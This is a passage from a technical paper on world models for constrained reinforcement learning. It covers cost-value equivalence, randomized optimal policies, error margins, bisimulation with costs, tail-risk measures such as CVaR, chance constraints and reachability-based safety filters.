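The direct remedy is to require correct cost values as well. Let the problem have $m$ costs, $c_1,\dots,c_m$, with budgets $q_1,\dots,q_m$. We call a world model jointly equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$, if it is PVE for the reward and for every one of these costs:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde v^{c_i}_\pi=v^{c_i}_\pi\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }i=1,\dots,m.$$

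### The same feasible policies and the same optima

Suppose $\Pi$ contains all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A policy is feasible if its cost values at the starting state $s_0$ are all within budget. Under joint equivalence, each policy has the same cost values in the model and the environment, so the same policies are feasible in both. Their reward values also match, so the best feasible policies are the same too. This holds for any budgets, so the same model still works if a regulator halves the limit.

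*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that in a discounted problem with a fixed starting state, if at least one policy meets the constraints, then some stationary policy is optimal. It is therefore enough to consider only stationary policies.

For one fixed budget, a planner needs less than joint equivalence. A model that doubled the cost of every policy already over the limit would still lead to the right choice. A model used for every possible budget must match each policy's cost value exactly. If it underestimated a policy's cost value, a budget between the estimate and the true value would make the policy feasible in the model but infeasible in the environment. An overestimate would cause the opposite error.

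As with PVE for reward alone, a single Bellman update per value function is enough to check the condition. If the model has the correct reward and cost functions, this means that in every state

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}[v_\pi(S')]=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}[v_\pi(S')]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}[v^{c_i}_\pi(S')]=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}[v^{c_i}_\pi(S')].$$

Each cost adds one equation per state and policy. For the one-step robot's action "fast", the reward equation is $0=0$ and the cost equation is $\tilde p(\text{hot})=0.5$.

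### Why the best policy may be random

In the robot example, "always slow" earns 0.90 and "always fast" exceeds the cost budget of 0.1. A robot that chooses "fast" with probability $x$ earns $0.9+0.1x$ at an expected cost of $0.5x$. The largest $x$ within the budget is 0.2, which earns 0.92, more than any safe deterministic policy.

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, build a planner around such mixtures, citing Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for the need to randomize. The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, like MuZero's, but at each node it estimates a whole curve, the highest reward attainable at each level of cost. The curve consists of straight pieces. If the remaining budget $\Delta$ falls between two neighboring corners with costs $c_l$ and $c_h$, the planner takes the costlier action with probability

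$$\frac{\Delta-c_l}{c_h-c_l},$$

which uses up the budget exactly. For the robot this is $(0.1-0)/(0.5-0)=0.2$. The predicted costs thus set the action probabilities directly, and an error in them changes how often the robot takes the risk.

According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, an optimal policy for a problem with $m$ constraints needs at most $m$ more actions than a deterministic policy uses. With one constraint, an optimal policy can therefore be deterministic in all but one state, where it mixes two actions, as in the factory with the carbon budget.

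### Why matching deterministic policies is not enough

The three-state example of Grimm and colleagues shows how a model can give the correct value for every deterministic policy but the wrong value for a randomized one. The states can be pictured as a row numbered 1 to 3. Action L moves the agent one state to the left and R moves it one state to the right, except that L in state 1 and R in state 3 leave it where it is. L earns 1 in states 1 and 2, and everything else earns nothing. The model differs from the environment only in that R in state 2 leads to state 3 half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2.

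The difference between the two versions does not affect any deterministic policy. If the policy chooses L in state 2, it never uses the transition that differs. If it chooses R there, an agent in state 2 or 3 can never reach state 1 and never takes L in state 2, so it earns nothing in either version.

Now let the policy toss a coin in state 2 and take L in the other two states, with $\gamma=0.9$. Once in state 1, the agent earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10. Starting from state 2, the environment and the model give

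$$v(2)=0.5\,(1+0.9\times 10)+0.5\times 0.9\times 0.9\,v(2),$$

$$\tilde v(2)=0.5\,(1+0.9\times 10)+0.5\times 0.9\times\big(0.5\times 0.9+0.5\big)\,\tilde v(2).$$

The solutions are about 8.40 and 8.73. Each R takes up two steps in the environment before the agent can toss the coin again, but often only one in the model.

With the same numbers, a policy can satisfy a constraint in the model but violate it in the real environment. If the payments are treated as costs, the version with the uncertain transition is the real environment, and the budget is 8.5, then the coin-tossing policy has a cost value of 8.40 in the model but a true cost value of 8.73.

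The policy's occupancy measure explains the discrepancy. This is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=s,A_t=a\}\Big].$$

Multiplying the occupancy measure by the rewards and summing gives the reward value at $s_0$, and doing the same with the costs gives the cost value. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when a randomized policy can be split, meaning that its occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies. The coin-tossing policy splits into two deterministic policies. The first takes L in state 2 and has value 10, and the second takes R there and has value 0. The environment and the model agree on these values, but the weights depend on the dynamics, and the first policy's weight is about 0.84 in the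 environment and 0.87 in the model.

The problem arises only if a run can return to the same state. If no state repeats, drawing an action on arrival in each state is equivalent to drawing one for every state in advance. Drawing in advance amounts to picking a deterministic policy at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the dynamics, so a model that is right for all deterministic policies is also right for randomized ones. This covers any finite-horizon problem in which the state includes a clock, in both the model and the environment, so it covers the robot. In the three-state example, an agent that had drawn R in advance would take R every time it returned to state 2, while an agent that flips the coin on each visit could take a different action.

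A planner can use this even when states recur. Piunovskiy and Zhang proved in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (2024) that, for a broad class of constrained problems, some mixture of a few deterministic policies is optimal. If the agent draws one of these policies at the start of each run and keeps to it, its reward and cost values are weighted averages of values that the model predicts correctly, so joint equivalence for deterministic policies is sufficient. This approach suits a robot that repeats a short task better than it suits the factory, which would draw once and then operate for years. The factory may draw a policy that exceeds the carbon budget, even though its expected emissions meet the limit.

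Some applications rule out randomized policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. If $\Pi$ contains only deterministic stationary policies, the proof above still works and the model has less to match. But planning becomes harder, because finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, while linear programming finds the best randomized one efficiently. McMahan's algorithm gets close to the deterministic optimum in polynomial time. Its policies can act differently in the same state depending on how much reward they still have to earn, so the model's values would have to be right with that target included in the state.

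### Planning with a margin

Trained models have errors. Suppose that, for every stationary policy, the model's cost value at $s_0$ is off by at most $e$ and its reward value by at most $e_r$. For a single constraint with budget $q$, the planner can allow for the error by using the smaller budget $q-e$ inside the model. The policy $\hat\pi$ that it selects then satisfies

$$v^c_{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\tilde v^c_{\hat\pi}+e\;\le\;(q-e)+e\;=\;q,$$

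so its true cost is within the original budget.

The margin may exclude the best policy, $\pi^*$, and the planner then gives up some reward. How much depends on whether there is a policy well inside the budget. Let $\pi_0$ be a policy whose true cost value is at most $q-z$, with slack $z$ of at least $2e$. Any policy with a true cost of at most $q-2e$ is certain to pass the planner's test, because the model can overstate its cost by no more than $e$. We can construct such a policy by mixing $\pi^*$ with a little of $\pi_0$. With $\alpha=2e/z$, take the average of their occupancy measures:

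$$d_\mu=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\pi^*}+\alpha\,d_{\pi_0}.$$

Some stationary policy $\mu$ has exactly this occupancy measure. Occupancy measures are the nonnegative solutions of a set of linear equations that balance the visits to each state against the transitions into it, and the average of two solutions is another solution. To recover the policy, divide $d_\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. Since values are linear in the occupancy measure,

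$$v^c_\mu\le(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,(q-z)=q-2e,$$

$$v_\mu=v_{\pi^*}-\alpha\,(v_{\pi^*}-v_{\pi_0}).$$

The planner could have chosen $\mu$ and preferred $\hat\pi$, so $\tilde v_{\hat\pi}\ge\tilde v_\mu$. Each of these two reward values is off by at most $e_r$, and therefore

$$v_{\pi^*}-v_{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2e}{z}\,\big(v_{\pi^*}-v_{\pi_0}\big)+2e_r.$$

In the robot example, "always slow" has no cost, so its slack is 0.1, and it earns 0.02 less than the optimum. With $e=0.01$ and $e_r=0$, the loss is at most $0.2\times 0.02=0.004$. A model that overstates every policy's cost by 0.01 produces exactly this loss. Using this model and a budget of 0.09, the planner can choose "fast" only 16% of the time and earns 0.916.

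If the slack is smaller than $2e$, the guarantee on reward no longer holds. With $e=0.06$, a model could assign "always slow" a cost of 0.06 when the tightened budget is 0.04, and the planner would find no acceptable policy. With several constraints, the argument applies only if a single policy has slack in all of them, and $\alpha$ becomes the largest of the ratios $2e_i/z_i$. The constraint with the least slack relative to its error therefore determines how much reward can be lost to the margin.

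The error bounds must hold for every policy the planner might choose. A low average error on test policies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the planner searches for high reward at low predicted cost and so favors policies whose cost the model underestimates.

#### From one-step errors to value errors

The term $2e_r$ is the bound for unconstrained planning. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) develops this bound into a general theory of models that match values only approximately. One of its results helps with choosing $e$. If $k$ steps of the model's Bellman operator, applied to a policy's true value function, are off by at most $\varepsilon$, then the model's value for that policy is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. The paper covers only reward, but the same argument holds for a cost function. At $\gamma=0.95$, guaranteeing a cost-value error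 of at most 0.01 with this bound requires single updates accurate to 0.0005, or five-step updates accurate to about 0.0023.

Their theory also shows a weakness in relying on the span condition, under which a model gets cost right because the cost value is a linear combination of functions it already matches. If the reward function is correct and the model's update for each of those functions is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the error for the combination can be as large as $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. (Grimm, Barreto and Singh prove a version for coefficients that sum to 1.) In the two-step robot task, the function that distinguishes hot from cool was ten times one reward value function minus ten times another, so the bound is $20\varepsilon$. Matching the cost value directly avoids this factor.

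*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) approximates the whole environment by replacing its continuous state space with a finite one. If the components of the problem vary smoothly enough, the paper derives rates at which the approximation improves as the number of states grows. Such a method uses states to represent all features of the environment, including those that affect neither reward nor cost.

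### Errors on the safe side

For safety alone, the model only has to avoid underestimating cost. If $\tilde v^c_\pi\ge v^c_\pi$ for every policy, then every policy within budget in the model is also within budget in the environment, and the planner needs no margin. Overestimates reduce the reward, but if they never exceed $u$ and $\pi_0$ has slack of at least $u$, the proof above gives a loss of at most $(u/z)(v_{\pi^*}-v_{\pi_0})+2e_r$. Tightening the budget by $e$ has the same effect as adding $e$ to every predicted cost, which turns an error of up to $e$ in either direction into an overestimate of at most $2e$.

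The robot shows the difference between the two directions. Suppose the planner uses the full budget of 0.1 and the model is wrong only about how often "fast" overheats the robot:

| Probability of overheating in the model | How often the planner chooses "fast" | True cost value | True reward value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 20% | 0.100 | 0.920 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.083 | 0.917 |
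| 1.0 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.910 |

Even planning with a model in which "fast" always overheats the robot loses only 0.01 of reward, while slightly underestimating the cost breaks the constraint. But a model that predicts the maximum cost for every policy is too pessimistic to be useful. It never underestimates cost, but it leaves the planner with no policy that appears to satisfy the constraint.

An ordinary squared-error loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates of cost equally, and trained models may well underestimate it. In Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, predicted costs were about a third too low. If this were true of every policy, a plan that used the whole budget in the model would exceed it by half in reality, and the planner would have to limit predicted cost to two thirds of the budget to stay within it.

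### Older equivalences that carry costs

Researchers compared systems with their simplified versions long before value equivalence, and one of the main tools is bisimulation. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, describe it as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. It sorts states into classes. Two states may share a class only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability:

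$$r(s,a)=r(t,a),\qquad P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid t,a)\quad\text{for all actions }a\text{ and classes }C.$$

The classes then serve as the states of a smaller model.

Even a strict equivalence such as bisimulation can miss differences in constraint cost if it is defined by reward. The robot's hot and cool final states give the same reward and have no successor states, so this bisimulation puts them in one class even though their costs differ. The natural fix is to treat each cost as another reward signal and also require $c_i(s,a)=c_i(t,a)$, which puts the two states in different classes.

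With that addition, the smaller model solves the constrained problem. For any policy in the environment, some policy on the classes has the same reward and cost values. It averages the original policy's action probabilities within each class, weighting each state by its share of the occupancy measure. The states in a class have the same rewards, costs and transition probabilities to other classes, so the averaging changes neither value.

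Bisimulation requires a model to match every step, whereas joint equivalence requires it to match only totals. Suppose a task has one action with four possible outcomes. The first is a wreck, with reward 0 and cost 1, and the other three have cost 0 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 in the environment, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 in the model. The expected reward is 1 and the expected cost is 0.1 in both, so the model is jointly equivalent. It is not bisimilar to the environment, because the four outcomes belong to different classes and three of the model's probabilities are wrong.

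Bisimulation is less strict when it compares states less often. Huang and colleagues let the agent plan over skills, which are policies that run for several steps, and compare states only where one skill ends and the next begins. Only the discounted sum of the rewards within a skill then has to match. Costs could be treated the same way, but the probabilities of reaching each class of equivalent states at the end of a skill would still have to match, apart from discounting.

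Turrini and Hermanns (2014), in *Cost Preserving Bisimulations for Probabilistic Automata*, build costs into the definition of bisimulation. Probabilistic automata generalize MDPs, and engineers use them to verify systems. One example in the paper is a wireless channel that relays a message through intermediate nodes, where the cost is the transmission power. An outside observer sees only the message going in and coming out, so the definition can skip the relay steps as long as it accounts for their cost. In the cost-preserving version, the costs of the skipped steps must match exactly. In a weaker version, called minor cost, the cost in one automaton only has to bound the cost in the other. This corresponds to a world model that may overestimate cost but never underestimate it.

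Even the weaker version constrains behavior more than joint equivalence does, because the visible actions and their probabilities must still match. But both relations continue to hold when engineers connect the automaton to others that run in parallel, so they can simplify one component of a large system without rechecking the rest. Joint equivalence does not guarantee this. If a second machine started whenever the task above ended with reward 2, the model would predict that it starts in 20% of runs instead of the true 30%, and would underestimate by a third any cost the second machine caused.

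## Is it enough to match the expected cost?

Matching the expected cost is enough when the budget limits the expected cost, as it does in a constrained MDP. But many practical limits apply to each episode, or run of the task. Suppose a robot ends each episode cool (cost 0), warm (cost 0.1) or hot (cost 1). In the environment, it ends hot with probability 0.1 and cool otherwise. In the model, it always ends warm. The expected cost is 0.1 in both. If reward does not depend on temperature, the model is jointly equivalent to the environment, and its cost function is correct. But if the limit is 0.5 per episode, the robot exceeds it in 10% of episodes in the environment and never in the model.

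The expected cost still says something about single episodes. Write $C$ for the total cost of an episode. Costs are never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C>d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

An expected cost of 0.1 therefore means that the chance of exceeding 0.5 is at most 20%. A designer whose model matches only expected costs could use this bound to set a smaller budget. Keeping the expected cost at or below 0.005 guarantees that the chance is at most 1%. But the planner would then reject many acceptable policies, including one that always costs exactly 0.1, well below the 0.5 limit.

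### The worst episodes

A common measure of bad outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst share $\alpha$ it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest cost that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed. The worst 10% of the real robot's episodes all end hot, so their average cost is 1, against 0.1 in the model. Half of the worst 20% end cool, which brings the average down to 0.5. At $\alpha=1$ the CVaR is the ordinary mean. (Some papers label the measure by the other share, so that the worst 10% appears as level 0.9.)

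Trained agents can have a large gap between mean and tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy on simulated control tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On PointPush1, a navigation task, one method had a mean cost of 20 but a CVaR of 204 for the worst 10% of episodes, even though it penalizes predicted tail cost during training. The CVaR is about ten times the mean, so practically all of the cost fell in that tenth of episodes. On another navigation task, an algorithm that constrains only expected cost had a mean of 19 and a CVaR of 139. Both agents also earned little reward. Neither uses a world model, so model errors can't explain the gap. A planner that uses a jointly equivalent model and an expected-cost budget could have the same problem, and it may not be visible in the model.

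### Planning for risk with a value-equivalent model

The closest theoretical work is about reward. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent that cares about risk can plan in a PVE model. Their first example has one state and two actions. Action $a$ always earns 0. Action $b$ has a random reward with mean 0, such as 1 or −1 with equal probability. With $\gamma=1/2$, the discounted return from always choosing $b$ is spread evenly over the interval from −2 to 2. In the model, $b$ always earns 0. Every policy has value 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is PVE. An agent that dislikes variance should choose $a$, but in the model it has no reason to prefer either action.

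Their Proposition 3.1 generalizes the example. A risk measure assigns a number to a distribution of returns. If planning for some risk measure in a PVE model always yields a policy that is optimal in the environment, then that measure must be an increasing function of the mean. The core of the proof is a one-step problem that can be built for any measure that gives different scores to two distributions with the same mean. Each of two actions draws its reward from one of these distributions, while in the model both actions earn the common mean for certain. The model is PVE, but both actions score the same in it, so a planner may choose the worse one.

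Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on the possible loss. It covers spectral risk measures, which sort outcomes from worst to best and take a weighted average that never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one. In the first version of the paper, Kastner and colleagues stated the bound for measures that give no weight to the best share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, there is an environment with a PVE model in which planning can lose at least

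$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

For returns, the CVaR at level $\tau$ is the average of the lowest share $\tau$, so $\varepsilon=1-\tau$. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=1/2$ and $\tau=0.1$, the loss is $2\times 0.9=1.8$. The one-state example gives the same figure, because the lowest tenth of the returns from $b$ lies between −2 and −1.6 and averages −1.8, while $a$ earns 0. The loss falls to 1 at $\tau=0.5$ and to 0 at $\tau=1$, where the CVaR is the mean. The proof uses this example with $\gamma=1/2$, and the result describes the worst case, not the loss to expect from a typical PVE model.

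Common designs make this kind of error likely. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so under a deterministic policy it predicts a single total cost from each starting state, and the predicted chance of breaking a limit is either 0 or 1. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, for a given continuous value function, a deterministic model can still predict the right average value one step ahead in a random environment. Their proof requires a connected state space, which ensures that some state has exactly the average value. In the robot example, the warm state has that value. The result justifies deterministic models for planning on averages, but a model can match those averages perfectly and still omit the tail of the cost distribution.

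A stochastic model can still predict the wrong variance. As described earlier, the usual value loss favors stochastic models whose predictions have too little variance. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting an estimate of the variance from the loss, but any model with the right mean then minimizes the corrected loss, whatever its variance.

### Matching a distribution or a few statistics

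Kastner and colleagues propose two stronger conditions. The first is distribution equivalence. In its "proper" form, it requires every policy to have the same distribution of returns in the model as in the environment, from every state:

$$\tilde\eta_\pi=\eta_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi,$$

where $\eta_\pi(s)$ is the distribution of the return from $s$. If $\Pi$ contains all stationary policies, a policy that is optimal in the model for any risk measure is also optimal in the environment, because every policy has the same score in both.

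A distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so a program has to store an approximation, such as a fixed number of quantiles. One Bellman update usually produces a distribution that this format can't represent exactly. The program must then project the result back into the format, so it never has the exact target that the model is supposed to match.

The second condition, statistical-functional equivalence, asks for less. The designer picks a finite list of statistics $\psi=(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_m)$, and the model must reproduce these for every policy:

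$$\psi_i(\tilde\eta_\pi)=\psi_i(\eta_\pi)\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }i=1,\dots,m.$$

Matching only the mean is PVE. Kastner and colleagues prove that a model matching a chosen set of statistics is sufficient for any risk measure that is a linear combination of those statistics, plus a constant.

Some statistics are easier to use than others. The mean has a Bellman equation, and so does the second moment, the expected square of the total. For a cost $c(s,a)$, expanding the square gives

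$$M_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,A)^2+2\gamma\,c(s,A)\,v^c_\pi(S')+\gamma^2M_\pi(S')\big].$$

The two moments determine the variance, $M_\pi-(v^c_\pi)^2$. Higher moments can also be computed recursively from the next states, but quantiles can't, because the quantiles at the next states don't determine the quantile at the current one. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) concludes that moments are the only statistics that capture the information in a return distribution exactly.

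A few moments constrain the tail only weakly. The robot in the earlier example has cost 1 with probability 0.1. Suppose a second model predicts a cost of 2.5 with probability 0.01, 0.5 with probability 0.15, and 0 otherwise. The mean and second moment are both 0.1 in each case. But the model predicts a cost above the limit of 0.5 in only 1% of episodes, while the true rate is 10%, and it gives a CVaR of 0.7 instead of 1 for the worst 10%. For the worst 1%, it overestimates CVaR, giving 2.5 when the true figure is still 1.

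#### How the idea performed

In their experiments, Kastner and colleagues used moments to plan for CVaR. They fitted three models to each of three small grid worlds with random outcomes: a maximum-likelihood model, a PVE model and a model that matched the first two moments of the return for 1,000 randomly drawn policies. In the four-room grid, the agent slips in 20% of its moves. Certain states give a small reward when it moves as intended and a large penalty when it slips. The average reward in these states is slightly positive, so an agent that considers only the average walks through them, while a cautious one goes around. In the other two grids, the agent can fall off a cliff or through the ice.

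Kastner and colleagues planned for the CVaR of the worst half of returns in each model and repeated the model fitting 20 times. In all three grids, the moment-matching model led to better policies than the PVE model. The linear-combination theorem does not cover this test, since CVaR is not a combination of two moments. The experiment is evidence that matching moments can help in practice, but they leave open how well such models do in general for measures outside the theorem.

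The second experiment was about when to exercise a stock option. The state is the stock price and the time left, and the agent either holds or exercises. Kastner and colleagues trained on simulated prices and tested on real prices of ten Dow stocks from 2016 to 2019. They gave an existing model-free algorithm for learning CVaR-optimal policies extra training data from either a PVE model or a model trained on statistics of the return distribution. After 10,000 interactions, with ten runs per setting, the version using the return-statistics model did markedly better than the original algorithm at all levels below about $\tau=0.8$. The version using the PVE model did poorly at low levels, where only the worst outcomes count, as Proposition 3.2 would suggest. When they added first two and then six irrelevant dimensions to the state, the return-statistics model's lead over a maximum-likelihood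 model grew. The argument for using a model's capacity on what planning requires thus seems to apply to risk as well as to averages.

### Which statistic does each limit need?

Kastner and colleagues study only reward. Applying their results to constraints means extending them by replacing the return with the total cost $C$, whose bad outcomes are in the upper tail. A constraint compares a statistic with a budget, so the statistic itself must be right, not just the ranking of policies.

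The argument behind Proposition 3.1 can be adapted to any limit on a statistic that differs between two cost distributions with the same mean. Suppose the environment has the distribution with the higher value of the statistic, the model has the other, and the budget lies between the two values. The model is jointly equivalent, but a policy that breaks the limit in the environment satisfies it in the model. Joint equivalence is therefore sufficient only for limits on quantities determined by the mean.

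The table shows five kinds of limit applied to the robot that ends hot in 10% of episodes and to the model in which the robot always ends warm.

| Limit on | Environment | Model | What must be tracked besides the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Probability of any cost | 0.1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Probability of a cost above 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Remaining budget |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 1 | 0.1 | Cost so far |
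| Entropic risk, $\beta=5$ | 0.55 | 0.1 | Time step, if costs are discounted |

The model overestimates the probability that any cost occurs, because it replaces a rare large cost with a small one that always occurs.

The probability of any violation is itself an expected cost. If the first violation costs 1, everything after it costs 0, and there is no discounting, then the expected total cost is the probability that a violation occurs. This expected cost has an ordinary Bellman equation, so a designer can add it to the list of costs in joint equivalence. If each episode can only cost 0 or 1, as in the earlier one-step robot example, the expected cost already is this probability. Safety filters handle limits that must hold at every step without exception.

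**Exceeding a total.** The current state is not enough to predict whether the total cost will exceed a limit, because that also depends on how much of the budget is left. For example, a robot might take three steps, each of which overheats it with probability 0.5 at a cost of 1, with a total cost limit of 1. A robot that is cool after two steps may or may not have overheated on the first. If it did, the last step breaks the limit with probability 0.5. If it didn't, the last step can't break the limit.

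Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore add the remaining budget $b$ and the time step $h$ to the state. Leaving out their rounding, the probability of a violation satisfies

$$q_\pi(s,b,h)=\mathbb{E}\big[q_\pi\big(S',\,b-\gamma^h c(s,A),\,h+1\big)\big],$$

with $q_\pi=1$ as soon as $b$ is negative, and $q_\pi=0$ if the episode ends before that. In the enlarged problem, the limit is again a limit on an expected cost, namely a charge of 1 when the budget runs out. Joint equivalence in that problem is sufficient. But the model now has to predict the average of a different function of the next state for every level of remaining budget, and each function it has to match can take up capacity.

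Lu and Yi avoid this question by estimating every transition probability, so that one model works for all budgets and policies. They prove that the number of samples needed for reward accuracy grows with the size of the problem as in an ordinary MDP, with an additional term for certifying the violation probability. The result assumes that each action has a bounded number of possible next states and that a solver for the planning problem is available, which may be hard to provide.

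**Tail cost.** *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains the CVaR of an episode's cost and writes it as a minimization. For the worst share $\alpha$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\Big\{u+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $u$, the expectation is the average amount by which the total cost exceeds $u$, and a planner can compute it if the state includes the cost so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires and Rowland, 2025) uses this kind of enlarged state to optimize the CVaR of returns. The best threshold differs between policies and is not known in advance, so the model has to give the correct expectation for a range of thresholds. If it does so for every threshold, it also gives the correct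 distribution of the total cost.

**Entropic risk.** A designer who can choose the risk measure has a more convenient option in

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big],$$

which weights high costs more heavily as $\beta$ grows and approaches the mean as $\beta$ goes to 0. According to Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, it is the only risk measure that planners can compute step by step without enlarging the state, apart from the time step, which changes the effective $\beta$ when costs are discounted. The drawback is that a limit on entropic risk is harder to explain to a regulator than a limit on the probability of an accident.

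The limits on totals and tails also change which policies matter. A robot with budget left can go fast, and one that has just overheated should slow down. Kastner and colleagues acknowledge that policies that use the history can do better on a risk measure than any policy that uses only the current state, but their theorems cover only current-state policies. A model that gives the right cost distribution for all current-state policies is not guaranteed to do so for a policy that depends on its remaining budget, so the designer must include such budget-dependent policies in $\Pi$.

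### Risk-aware planning in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on tail limits changes the agent but not the world model. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) trains an agent to estimate the distribution of cost and to raise its penalty when the CVaR of cost over recent episodes is too high. The agent had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 benchmark tasks. *PIGDreamer* (2025) trains a safe agent entirely on sequences generated by its world model, but it estimates only the expected cost from them.

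*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) comes closer to a combination by adding a CVaR limit to the kind of tree search that MuZero uses. The number of visits its guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the tail share, so a limit on the worst 10% takes 100 times as many visits as a limit on the mean. A second version of the algorithm adds a margin for errors in the learned dynamics, and the margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often. This suits errors that come from too few samples, but if the model has replaced a 10% hazard with its average, more simulated visits will return the same wrong answer.

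*StressDream* (2026) looks directly for rare failures by steering a video world model toward plausible outcomes with low predicted safety scores. In a test with a simulated car, steering without the plausibility constraint produced many false alarms. The method requires a model that can still generate the rare outcome, so it would not work on the model where the robot always ends warm, which has no hot state to steer toward.

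*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) trains generative models of which states a policy will visit and how often, in enough detail to give the full distribution of returns for any deterministic reward function supplied afterwards. A cost function could take the place of the reward. This requires much more than value equivalence, because the model must represent the policy's possible futures whether or not they affect reward.

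Getting the statistic right still does not guarantee a usable policy. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on a navigation task with many hazards, including penalties based on CVaR and a state that includes the remaining budget. In every family, return fell toward zero before the tail of the cost distribution came within budget. But in simulated locomotion, several methods kept the tail within budget while maintaining high return. The difference seems to lie in the tasks, since only the locomotion agents could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding.

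## Which policies must the model get right for a safety filter?

A safety filter enforces a limit at every step rather than on average. It checks each action the task policy proposes and substitutes one from a backup policy if the proposed action could lead to a failure. The task policy can be a planner with a reward-trained model or a person with a joystick. The filter needs its own model to predict where a proposed action leads.

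A safety filter must check for more than immediate violations. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which the system can't avoid a catastrophic failure later. For example, a car is 4 meters from a wall and moving 3 meters per step, and braking lowers its speed by 1 meter per step before each move. If it brakes now, it covers 2 meters, then 1, and stops 1 meter from the wall. If it holds its speed for one more step, it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is 1 meter away and needs 3 meters to stop.

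### The worst moment on the way

Many filters measure this kind of danger with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. The designer supplies a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. For the car it can be the distance to the wall. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will reach from there if it acts as safely as possible:

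$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

The safety value is 1 for the car at 4 meters. After one more step at full speed it is −2, counting distance past the wall as negative. A cost value adds up harm over time, but here only the worst moment counts. The Bellman equation therefore has a minimum where the cost value has a sum:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

This equation can have many solutions. For a car parked 1 meter from the wall it reads $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which any number up to 1 satisfies. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, brought a discounted version into reinforcement learning to solve this problem. With an average over next states, for environments with random outcomes, it is

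$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a \mathbb{E}_p\big[V(S')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

We write $\mathcal{B}V$ for the right-hand side. Averaging, taking the best action and taking the minimum with a fixed number can't widen the gap between two guesses at $V$, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. The equation $V = \mathcal{B}V$ therefore has a single solution, $V^*$, as the ordinary Bellman equation does. For the parked car the solution is 1.

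The filter accepts a proposed action if the safety value it predicts for the next state exceeds a small threshold $\delta$. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy, which takes the action with the highest predicted safety value.

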